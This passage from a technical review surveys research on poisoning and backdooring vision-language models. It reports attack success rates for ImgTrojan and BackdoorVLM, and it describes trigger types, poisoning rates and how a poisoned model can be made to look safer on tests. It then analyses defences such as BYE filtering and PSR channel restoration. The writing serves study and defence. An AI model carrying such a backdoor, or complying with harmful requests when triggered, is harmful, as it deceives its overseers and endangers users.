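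The fine-tuned model scored much worse on image questions than on text. At rank 128, it scored 70.71 on image questions and 41.19 on text, where higher is worse. At rank 8, it scored 39.12 and 1.19, so a company that tested it only with text would have found almost nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only safety tests may seriously underestimate the damage to a VLM.

That advice is sensible, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests used different questions. Under the scoring instructions, misdescribing an image also counts as a possible sign of misalignment, which can only raise scores on the image test. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for a photograph and a written description of it.

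The gap may also come from the training data, which always included an image. If so, a VLM trained on harmful text alone might do worse on text-only questions than on questions with images.

### Misconduct or lost ability

Gulati and Raval do not report the fine-tuned model's ordinary accuracy or a separate score for whether its answers made sense, so some of the apparent misalignment could be lost ability. In one example, the model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the answer received a misalignment score of 95, although a model can give such an answer because it is broken rather than malicious.

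Domingues and colleagues measured both problems in eight open models, including Gemma-3-4B, using text only. For each kind of misconduct, such as deception or discrimination, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r_0$, with the rate afterwards, $r_1$:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer they counted was misaligned. For example, if the rate rose from 20% to 40%, $\Delta$ would be 0.25.

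Gemma-3-4B's misconduct score averaged 0.217 across the 13 harmful datasets. The model also lost 5.85 percentage points on tests of ordinary ability, and its share of coherent answers fell by 16.7 points. The researchers excluded incoherent answers when they measured misconduct, so incoherence does not explain the score. Lost knowledge might explain part of it, since a false answer can look like deception.

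Broad misconduct should be easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. Anyone who showed the rank-128 model a few ordinary photographs would probably see something wrong. However, a short test could miss milder cases. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on a widely used set of eight questions, although their answers to other questions had become more discriminatory.

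### Partial repairs

Gulati and Raval tried to repair the rank-128 model by fine-tuning it again on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject. Its score on image questions fell from 70.71 to 40.79, but the repair was incomplete. In one example, the repaired model no longer described skydiving and instead gave a judgmental, stereotyped description, which scored 55.

They also tried activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors while it answers and leaves the weights alone:

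1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and record their vectors at one layer.
2. Subtract the original model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences. The result, $c$, represents the typical change that fine-tuning caused.
3. Each time the fine-tuned model computes a vector $h$ at that layer, replace it with $h-\alpha c$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

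The best score was 50.36, at layer 20 with a steering strength of 1.7. The same strength at layer 25 gave 69.09, hardly better than no steering. Gulati and Raval suggest that too much steering made the answers at layer 25 less coherent. If so, the score rises when a model becomes incoherent, which is another reason to doubt that it measures only misconduct.

They had hoped steering would work because ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's vectors. But they analysed those vectors rather than the differences between them and the original model's vectors, so the ten directions may capture much ordinary content as well as the harmful behaviour.

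Repairs have worked better in some text experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred benign examples restored GPT-4o's good behaviour. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Gulati and Raval did not report a check for this. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some repairs only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. Such a repair would leave the model with something much like a backdoor.

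### Evidence from other models

Results from one small model cannot show how common the effect is in VLMs. Experiments on text models suggest that it varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more affected. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they might have missed an effect that appears mainly in very large models.

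The two newest models in the study changed least, with average values of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. LoRA changed attention in only a quarter of Qwen3.8's layers, because the rest use a different design, so the fine-tuning may have had less effect on that model. The small changes therefore may not mean that newer models are safer.

How long a model trains also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Gulati and Raval trained each model for one full pass through the training data and did not report results from earlier in the run.

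Safety can also decline when nobody has poisoned the data. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned audio models on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful content, compliance with harmful requests rose from less than 10% to as much as 87.12%. A company whose model becomes too compliant therefore cannot assume that an attacker is responsible.

### Harmful compliance that needs a chosen picture

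A backdoor can confine the loss of safety to inputs the attacker controls. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) poisoned a few of the 9,198 images used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, then sent the model harmful requests together with a poisoned image. The table shows how often the model complied in two versions of the attack, as judged by ChatGPT and, for version A, by a second judge.

| Poisoned images | Actual share | Share printed in the paper | Version A | Version A, second judge | Version B |
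|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 92 | 1% | 0.01% | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% |

The paper's description of the dataset adds a percent sign to fractions, so the printed percentages are 100 times too small. For example, 92 divided by 9,198 is 0.01, or 1%.

With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded 60.0% of the time in one version and never in the other. A model fine-tuned on the same images without poison complied with 8.8% of requests. One poisoned image can be enough, but the result depends heavily on the details of the attack. Whether more poison helps also depends on the judge. Version A worked best with 92 poisoned images when ChatGPT scored the responses, but with one when the second judge did.

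These rates may be higher than for harmful requests in general, because Tao and colleagues kept only requests for which at least one existing attack had worked. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and a different model, Qwen-VL-Chat, were also less vulnerable to version A. With nine poisoned images, LLaVA-1.5-13B complied 27.3% of the time in version A and 22.2% in version B. With 1% poisoning, Qwen-VL-Chat complied 23.1% of the time in version A and 30.1% in version B, compared with 11.3% for the original model.

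Poisoning barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks. After training with one poisoned image, the two models scored 7.72 and 7.02 on the CIDEr caption measure, compared with 6.91 for the model trained on clean data. Their question-answering scores were 44.4 and 45.1, compared with 43.9. The effect of the poisoning lies mainly in the language model's middle and late layers rather than in the projector.

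A user is very unlikely to activate this backdoor by accident, because the trigger is a particular picture from the training set. The backdoor mainly helps someone who has that picture and wants the model to answer harmful requests.

### A poisoned model that looks safer

*BackdoorVLM* measured whether models poisoned at a rate of about 1% still refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent, which caption and question-answering scores do not show. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, including results for a simplified version of ImgTrojan.

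| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, without trigger | LLaVA-1.5, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.6% | – | 7.5% | – |
| Rare word | 0.0% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Chosen picture (ImgTrojan) | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Cartoon blended over the image | 0.0% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 69.0% |
| Small noise patch | 26.1% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
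| Faint stripes | 28.2% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 34.6% |

For most triggers, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 never complied with harmful requests that lacked the trigger, whereas the original model complied 35.6% of the time. The poisoned model became stricter because its training set included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, as well as compliant answers to similar requests with it. The refusals were meant to keep the backdoor hidden.

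The patch and the stripes probably failed because the models could not reliably detect them, as in the car and banana task, and so learned a mixture of compliance and refusal. With about 5% poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 learned to use the patch. It complied 99.7% of the time when the patch was present and 0.3% of the time when it was absent.

The exact improvement over the original model is uncertain because *BackdoorVLM* judged compliance by the opening words of each answer, and only the poisoned models had learned to begin with the expected words. The training and test requests also came from the same benchmark, so the extra refusals might not extend to very different requests. But a company that compared the two LLaVA-1.5 models on an ordinary safety test like this one would rate the poisoned model as safer.

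## Why ordinary performance survives

In most of the experiments with triggers, the poisoned model kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) offers a way to understand this by treating a backdoor as multitask learning, in which one model learns its normal task and the attacker's task at the same time. Both tasks draw on the same possible answers, so the model needs a feature of the input, the trigger, to determine which task applies.

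### Fitting both parts of the loss

Suppose first that the model cannot detect the trigger. A share $q$ of the examples are poisoned, each example has only two possible answers, and the model gives the attacker's answer the same probability $p$ every time. The average loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. With 1% poisoning, the attacker's answer would therefore get a probability of 1%. A model that always writes its most probable answer would never produce it, with or without the trigger. This matches the result for the small patch in *BackdoorVLM*, which caused no refusals on LLaVA-1.5 at a 1% poisoning rate.

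If the model can detect the trigger, it can give the attacker's answer a probability near 1 when the trigger is present and near 0 otherwise. The loss on both poisoned and clean examples then approaches zero, so giving up the ordinary answers would not lower it further. In this simple case, detecting the trigger lowers the average loss by up to 0.06 at a 1% poisoning rate and up to 0.20 at 5%. This difference may help explain why LLaVA-1.5 learned the patch only at 5%.

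A similar argument applies to each training step. Let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the clean and poisoned losses. Each gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its loss fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_p$, which reduces the poisoned loss, changes the clean loss by about $-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_p$. If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), this product is zero and the step hardly affects the clean loss.

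*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that earlier research identified orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. It also proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in certain simple models with a limited effect on clean data. The attacker in the proof can make that example as strong as necessary, but pixel values in a photograph have fixed limits, so the result does not apply directly to VLMs.

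Orthogonality is not guaranteed. In the robot experiments by Huang and colleagues, clean and poisoned demonstrations often pulled the weights in conflicting directions. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also mentions attacks with low orthogonality, which existing defences handle especially badly.

### Reading the trigger from the projector's output

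*ProjLens* looked inside poisoned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B to find out how they separate the two tasks. Because the researchers trained only the projector, any sign of the trigger had to reach the unchanged language model through the projector's output. They tested four backdoors:

- Noise over the whole image caused a refusal.
- A small green patch added a sentence to the caption.
- A red prohibition sign produced a caption about a pink elephant in the sky.
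- An oil-painting style made the model comply with harmful requests.

For each backdoor, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell from the projector's output whether an image contained the trigger. The probes' F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that were correct with the share of triggers found, ranged from 71.0% to 98.2% on the four successful backdoors. With two weak triggers, a tiny patch and faint noise in a small square, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% and 7.7% of the time, and the probes scored 19.4% and 56.1%.

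*ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor can form only if the projector makes the trigger separable from the rest of the image. The two failures fit this idea, but F1 does not predict success well among the other four. The prohibition sign had the lowest F1 of the four, 71.0%, although its attack succeeded 97.0% of the time. A probe that labelled every image as triggered would score 66.7% if half the images were triggered. The sign's F1 was probably low because the probe used the average of all the image vectors, which dilutes a small object, while the language model receives each vector separately.

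The poisoning may contribute little to the 98.2% score on oil paintings, because an untampered projector probably also produces distinctive vectors for them. The published scores cover only poisoned projectors.

A probe trained on labelled examples can also succeed where a defender who doesn't know the trigger would fail. *FreqDoor* tested Spectral Signatures, a method that flags training samples whose internal vectors stand out. The method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned sample above a random clean one, was 0.485 on InstructBLIP and 0.463 on LLaVA, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* cites the attacks Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch as counter-examples to the idea that poisoned samples always form a separate cluster.

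### A few important directions in the weights

The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers of weights. For each layer, *ProjLens* subtracted the original weights from the poisoned ones and split the difference into simple components:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\cdots$$

Each component measures how far an input points along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies that by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of another direction, $u_i$, to the output. A matrix made of $k$ such components has rank $k$.

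The total change to the projector was not low-rank. In the second layer, the largest component accounted for only about 20% of the variance in three of the backdoors and less than half in the jailbreak. A search for individual neurons that responded only to the trigger in the refusal version found none. But the total change includes everything the projector learned from the clean examples, so the part responsible for the backdoor could still be small.

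To test this, they removed the largest components and remeasured the model's performance. The table shows the results of removing one component from either layer. The starting scores are so low that they must come from triggered images.

| Backdoor and measure | No trigger | With trigger | With trigger, one component removed from layer 1 | With trigger, one component removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
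| Refusal, accuracy | 66.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% |
| Added sentence, caption score | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| False caption, caption score | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Jailbreak, harmless answers | 99.2% | about 29% | 86.9% | 37.9% |

Removing components worked well against the refusal and jailbreak backdoors when the researchers chose the right layer, but it hardly helped with the added sentence. Even after they removed up to five components from one layer, the caption scores for the other two backdoors never rose above 0.42, less than half their normal level. The claim that backdoors depend on a low-rank part of the projector therefore has strong support in two of the four cases.

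The researchers also tried to rebuild the refusal backdoor by starting with the original projector and adding components of the change. Adding one component had no effect. Adding three from each layer produced refusals 75.4% of the time, and the best combination reached 89.1%, close to the 91.8% for the complete poisoned projector. Rebuilding the backdoor takes more components than removing it because every essential part must be present for it to work, so losing any one of them can disable it.

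### A shift in one direction

*ProjLens* next compared the vectors that the original and poisoned projectors produced for the same image. Fine-tuning had shifted the vectors mainly in one direction, which was nearly the same for clean and triggered images. The average similarity between the two groups was 92.4% for the refusal backdoor and more than 99% for the others. But the size of the shift varied greatly between parts of an image.

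The researchers translated the refusal version's direction into words by comparing it with the language model's word vectors. "Given" and "nor" ranked first 40% of the time, and "I" and "m" were also common. The attacker's sentence begins "I'm sorry" and contains "given", though not "nor", so the match is suggestive but incomplete.

Within an image, the shift was larger where the vision encoder's vector was longer, with a correlation above 0.95. *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger changes the length of some of these vectors, and that the poisoned projector then shifts them far enough to change the answer. The vectors of clean images shift in the same direction, but too little to change the answer.

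As a hypothetical example, suppose the poisoned projector shifts each input by half its length, and the model can only refuse or answer correctly. Let the probability of a refusal be $1/(1+e^{6-s})$, where $s$ is the shift, so that a refusal is more likely than the correct answer when $s$ exceeds 6.

| Input | Length | Shift | Probability of refusal | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, original model | 8 | 0 | 0.2% | Correct |
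| Clean image, poisoned model | 8 | 4 | 11.9% | Correct |
| Weak trigger, poisoned model | 9 | 4.5 | 18.2% | Correct |
| Strong trigger, poisoned model | 14 | 7 | 73.1% | Refusal |

Both models give the correct answer on clean images, so an accuracy test would show no difference between them. But poisoning has made the refusal about 50 times as probable. If the poisoned model sampled its answers according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do, it would refuse about one clean request in eight.

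*ProjLens* calls its explanation a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In a linear layer, doubling the length of an input vector doubles the effect of any change to the weights, so some correlation between length and shift would appear even without a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning could also produce a shared direction, for example by making all answers shorter. Repeating the analysis on a projector fine-tuned only on clean data would help rule this out. A more direct test would be to lengthen the vectors of a clean image and see whether the model refuses.

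### What the ordinary scores hide

The refusal version's accuracy on clean questions rose from 57.9% to 66.7%, probably because the training data included clean examples.

The rise in the refusal's probability on the same clean inputs, from 13.3% to 50.9%, does not mean that the model was about to refuse half the time. *ProjLens* averages over the tokens of the target sentence:

$$P=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x,I)\Big).$$

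Each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier ones. If the refusal is 24 tokens long, an average of 50.9% corresponds to a probability of $0.509^{24}$ for the whole sentence, or about one in 11 million. The model may have memorised how the sentence continues after "I'm sorry" without becoming much more likely to start it. The probability of the first few tokens would be a better measure of hidden risk.

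The jailbreak version improved on its training task but got worse on two other benchmarks. Its share of harmless answers without the trigger rose from 25.0% to 99.2%, but its score on POPE fell from 80.2% to 62.5%. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, so guessing would score about 50%. The jailbreak version also lost 6.6 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. The other three versions changed by two points or less on POPE.

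The poison may not have caused this damage. The clean examples for the jailbreak taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and training on many refusals could by itself make a model worse at answering simple questions about pictures. Either way, it would be wrong to describe this model's performance as "preserved".

A poisoned model can also reach the same answer as a clean one while focusing on different parts of the image. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) compared a clean and a poisoned model on a question about the tie on a cat. In two of the middle layers, the clean model focused mainly on the tie, while the poisoned one gave more attention to the cat. The patterns became similar again in deeper layers. However, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that TrojVLM relied on much the same regions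 of a clean image as an untampered model did. Both comparisons rest on selected examples, so they do not show how common such differences are.

### Which part of the model learns the behaviour

Tao and colleagues also tested where a backdoor forms, using the ImgTrojan attack, in which a chosen picture makes the model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned 1% of the data and trained one part of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time. Training only the projector gave success rates of 22.3% and 8.8% for the two versions of the attack, and the second rate is the same as for a model fine-tuned without poison. Training four layers in the middle of the language model gave 65.2% and 62.7%. Training either the first four or the last four layers gave rates in between.

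Some researchers concluded that the backdoor cannot form in the projector's output and is probably hidden in the language model. *ProjLens* shows that this is not always true, since its jailbreak succeeded 82.0% of the time with only the projector trained. *FreqDoor* also describes training only the projector, and its attack worked on three vision-language models.

In its jailbreak experiment, *ProjLens* poisoned a far larger share of the data than Tao and colleagues did in ImgTrojan. Its target was also easier, because the model only had to begin a compliant answer. In ImgTrojan, the model learns to describe the chosen picture with a long jailbreak prompt, which influences its later answers. It would probably be hard to make an unchanged language model write out that prompt by training only the projector.

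*BackdoorVLM* compared training different parts of LLaVA-1.5 under the same conditions, with a small patch as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. The table gives the attack success rates when the researchers trained all the weights in the named parts.

| Parts trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | "Car" to "banana" | False image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
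| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Several parts of a multimodal model can learn a backdoor, and the best part to train depends on the behaviour. Training the vision encoder worked better for making the model respond as if it had received a different image, while training the language model worked better for replacing one word in an otherwise normal answer. The paper states that success rises consistently for every behaviour as training extends to the language model and projector, but the results for the first behaviour contradict this.

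These experiments show which parts can implant the behaviour when trained alone, but not which part matters most when everything trains together. A part that learns the behaviour well on its own may play a smaller role when other parts are also changing. In the second version of ImgTrojan, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time when training was limited to four middle layers, compared with 28.1% for the standard method, which trained the whole language model and the projector.

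Finding where a backdoor is mainly stored requires a different experiment. Researchers could poison the whole model, then replace one part at a time with its counterpart from a model trained on clean data. If the backdoor still worked after they replaced the projector, it would not depend on the projector, even if training the projector alone had been enough to create one. A repair that restored only the projector could therefore leave a backdoor in the language model intact.

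A part of the model also has to receive enough information to recognise the trigger, which is why training only the language model failed in the speech experiments by Fortier and colleagues. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* uses a mismatch between the question and the image as its trigger, such as asking what colour tie the dog is wearing when the picture shows a cat. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, the projector never receives the question, so the language model has to detect the mismatch.

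### Planted through text, activated through an image

An attacker may be able to activate a backdoor through a kind of input that was not used in the poisoning. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language models by fine-tuning them on text alone. One trigger was the word "BadMagic", and the backdoored behaviours included refusing a request and insulting the user.

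Many VLMs feed image vectors and word vectors to the language model as a single sequence. If an image produced the same vector as the trigger word, the language model might respond as if the word were there. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted the trigger's vectors among those of a plain black image, changing 10% of the positions. The table shows how often some of the models refused a request when the text trigger was "BadMagic".

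| Model | Trigger word in the text | No trigger | Trigger vectors in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 6.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 99.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 98.0% | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The transfer ranged from complete to absent, depending on the model. The paper's headline claim of up to 330% improvement over the text trigger appears to come from a backdoor that already worked poorly. On Gemma-3-4B, one text trigger produced an insult for only 18.5% of photographs, while ten inserted vectors did so for 80.0%.

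Because inserting vectors directly does not prove that a real picture could produce them, Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to photographs that would have the same effect, using 100 photographs for each of eight poisoned models. They succeeded on five models, where the share of photographs that worked ranged from 4%, on two of the models, to 100%. The search requires the model's weights and knowledge of the original trigger.

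Despite these limits, a captioning service is at risk even if its users cannot type a trigger word. An attacker who planted the backdoor and has a copy of the model might be able to hide an equivalent signal in a photograph.

Llama-3.2 showed no transfer in a further test on photographs, even when the researchers replaced 90% of the image vectors. Its image vectors are not part of the word sequence and instead enter the language model through separate layers, a design called cross-attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that this design could be a defence. However, word vectors may be the wrong kind of input for those layers, so a different image trigger might still work.

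The same study shows that poisoned fine-tuning can also damage ordinary performance. After text-only training to refuse when a trigger word was present, InternVL-3-14B refused to describe any of the ordinary photographs in the test, with each of the four text triggers used. The clean examples contained no images, so the training loss did not penalise changes in the model's answers about images. BadVLMDriver had a similar problem when its training data left out the unaltered street scenes.

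### Poisoning without a trigger

This explanation fits less well when the poisoning has no trigger. Shadowcast changes the model's ordinary answers about a subject the attacker chose, and general test scores stay the same mainly because few test questions concern that subject.

Gulati and Raval trained a model on prejudiced answers about faces. The model did not keep its ordinary behaviour, because neither a trigger nor a narrow subject limited the damage.

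## Finding poisoned data and repairing models

The defences a company can use depend on its access to the training data and the model. A vendor that fine-tunes a model has the training data and can clean it. A company that buys a fine-tuned model usually lacks the data, but it may have the model's weights, the public weights the supplier started from, and a few examples it trusts. A company that can only send inputs to a model has to look for suspicious answers during use. Researchers have tested all these approaches on VLMs, mostly on captioning and question answering with triggers in the image.

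### Removing suspicious training samples

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, designed a filter for vendors that have the training data but no examples they know to be clean. The filter, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. A poisoned model tends to concentrate its attention on the trigger patch, and BYE looks for this concentration:

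1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Run the model on every training sample and record how it distributes its attention over the image as it begins its answer.
3. At each layer, calculate the entropy of this distribution, which is low when the attention is concentrated.
4. Keep only the layers where the samples form two clearly separate groups.
5. Average each sample's entropy over those layers, divide the samples into two groups, and discard the group with the lower entropy.
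6. Fine-tune again on the remaining samples.

If $a_t$ is the share of attention on image patch $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t a_t\log a_t.$$

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. Attention spread equally over all of them has an entropy of $\log 576\approx 6.4$, while attention spread equally over only nine has an entropy of $\log 9\approx 2.2$.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. In 10% of the samples, they put a small black square in the middle of the image and changed the answer to "Backdoor Attack!". The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data with fine-tuning after BYE.

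| Dataset | LLaVA, attack success | LLaVA, clean score | InternVL, attack success | InternVL, clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 97.3% → 0.05% | 91.7 → 89.6 | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
| IconQA (questions about diagrams) | 87.9% → 0.0% | 80.5 → 83.4 | 92.1% → 6.9% | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |
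| RSVQA (questions about satellite images) | 99.9% → 0.0% | 72.0 → 72.8 | 99.8% → 7.2% | 65.2 → 66.1 |

The paper's claim of near-zero attack success is accurate for LLaVA but not for InternVL. The share of poisoned samples that BYE missed does not explain the difference. For InternVL on the satellite images, BYE missed only about 0.2% of them, yet the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time. For LLaVA on IconQA, it missed about 13.6%, and the attack never succeeded.

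BYE also worked when the patch moved around the image or when there were several patches. Rong and colleagues did not test it on triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a blended cartoon, or on trigger words in the question. These triggers need not draw the model's attention to one spot. They also tested only a 10% poisoning rate. At 1%, the poisoned group would be a tenth the size and probably harder to separate from clean samples in which the model focuses on a small detail.

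### The cost of filtering

A filter that removes too much will waste good data. Suppose a company has 10,000 samples, of which 1,000 (10%) are poisoned, and its filter drops 2,000 (20%). Even if the filter catches every poisoned sample, the other 1,000 it drops are clean. The company loses 1,000 of its 9,000 clean samples, or 11.1%. If $p$ is the poisoned share and $d$ the dropped share, the share of clean data lost when the filter catches all the poison is

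$$\frac{d-p}{1-p}.$$

If only 1% of the samples were poisoned, dropping 20% would remove 19.2% of the company's clean data. The company does not know $p$ in advance, so it cannot simply set $d$ to match.

Dropping 20% at random would be much worse. On average, it would remove 1,800 clean samples and only 200 poisoned ones, so 10% of the remaining data would still be poisoned. When Rong and colleagues tried this on ScienceQA with LLaVA, the attack's success rate fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%.

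BYE discards far less clean data. For LLaVA on IconQA, its reported accuracy implies that it removed 864 poisoned samples and about one clean one. On Flickr30k, it removed about 803 poisoned samples and 35 clean ones. Even these small losses could matter if the filter kept removing the same kind of clean sample. In a set of X-rays, for example, the clean images with the lowest entropy might be those where the diagnosis depends on one small spot.

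### Replacing implausible answers

During fine-tuning, *BYORn* (2026), short for "Bootstrap Your Own Responses", keeps the images but replaces poisoned answers with answers that the model generates itself. Poisoned answers often make little sense for their image and question, so the method uses the pre-trained model to identify them. For example, if a triggered photograph of a dog came with a refusal, the model might train on its own description of the dog instead. It would then learn to behave normally when the trigger is present.

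*BYORn* reports that its method increases resistance to backdoors while preserving ordinary performance, and that it balances the two better than earlier defences. The method does not have to discard clean samples, but it could damage some of them. Fine-tuning is most useful where the pre-trained model is wrong, and in those cases the model may rate a correct answer as implausible. For example, if a radiologist's report named a disease that was rare in the pre-training data, the method might replace the report with a worse one generated by the model.

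An implausibility check also detects little in clean-label pairs, because their text is correct. Shadowcast may be a partial exception, because the vision encoder represents its altered photographs as similar to images of a different subject. A pre-trained model with the same encoder might therefore rate the correct caption as implausible, even though a human reviewer would not.

### Further training on clean data

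The simplest repair for someone who receives a finished model is to fine-tune it on trusted examples. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both tested this repair as a comparison for their own methods.

The two studies used the same models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, for captioning and question answering. They also used the same six attacks: a patch, a blended cartoon, a slight image warp, an invisible signal that differs from image to image, TrojVLM and VLOOD. The attacker always trained only the projector, or the equivalent modules in Qwen3-VL, and the target phrase was "you have been hacked lol".

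Two studies disagree about how well fine-tuning on clean data counters poisoning attacks. In LLaVA captioning, Liu and colleagues found that it cut the success rates of the cartoon, warping and invisible-signal attacks to 1.8% or less, but left the other three attacks above 93%. Yang and colleagues, who used 1,000 clean examples, found that the cartoon, warping and invisible-signal attacks still succeeded 83.6% to 96.3% of the time.

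Results differed for Qwen3-VL on question answering. In the first study, five of the six attacks still had success rates above 89% after clean fine-tuning. In the second, clean fine-tuning reduced five of them to 7.2% or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 84% to between 8.7% and 65.0%. Training on correct answers to the same kind of question should not reduce accuracy this much, so the training settings were probably unsuitable. The comparison may therefore understate how well clean fine-tuning can work.

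Clean fine-tuning also gave mixed results on speech models, and the INFUSE backdoor in robots survived it almost intact. In practice, a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the repair has worked.

### Restoring fragile channels

Another repair returns part of the model to its original weights. Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a poisoned projector harmed the model's performance on clean images more than the same changes to a clean projector did. They call this projection fragility and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with three of the attacks and 64 images from each of two datasets.

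The Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR) method uses this fragility to select which parts of the projector to repair. It works on channels, the individual numbers in a layer's output, each of which has its own row of weights. The defender needs the finished model, the original projector and a small set of clean examples (256 in the study).

PSR temporarily replaces the output $u_i$ of channel $i$ with

$$\tilde{u}_i=\theta_i(1+\delta_i)\,u_i,$$

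where $\delta_i$ is a small perturbation and $\theta_i$ is a score between 0 and 1. The scores all start at 1.

1. **Perturb.** Find the perturbations, of at most 1.6% in either direction, that most increase the loss on the clean examples.
2. **Select.** Adjust the scores to reduce the loss with and without those perturbations, with a penalty that favours low scores. Channels that do more harm when perturbed tend to get lower scores. After 1,000 rounds of these two steps, select the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer.
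3. **Restore.** Return the selected channels to their original weights and leave the others alone.

Across all six attacks, both models and both tasks, PSR reduced success rates from 90.6–99.9% to at most 1.7%. The table gives averages over the six attacks. Two columns show the results of restoring the same number of channels but choosing them at random or by the size of their weights.

| Model and task | Attack success, no repair | Random channels restored | Channels with largest weights restored | PSR | Clean score before and after PSR |
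|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 121.8 → 121.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 98.6% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 68.8 → 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 94.5% | 41.0% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 126.6 → 125.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 93.6% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 75.1 → 75.5 |

Restoring a random 30% of the channels was enough to remove most of the effect in three of the four rows. These backdoors seem to depend on many channels working together, so restoring almost any third of the channels disrupts them. The fragility scores made the biggest difference in Qwen3-VL captioning, where one attack still succeeded 67.8% of the time after random restoration.

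LLaVA-1.5 poisoned with VLOOD lost the most ordinary performance, with question-answering accuracy falling from 41.6% to 26.6%. A buyer would probably have rejected that model anyway, because the other poisoned versions scored about 74%.

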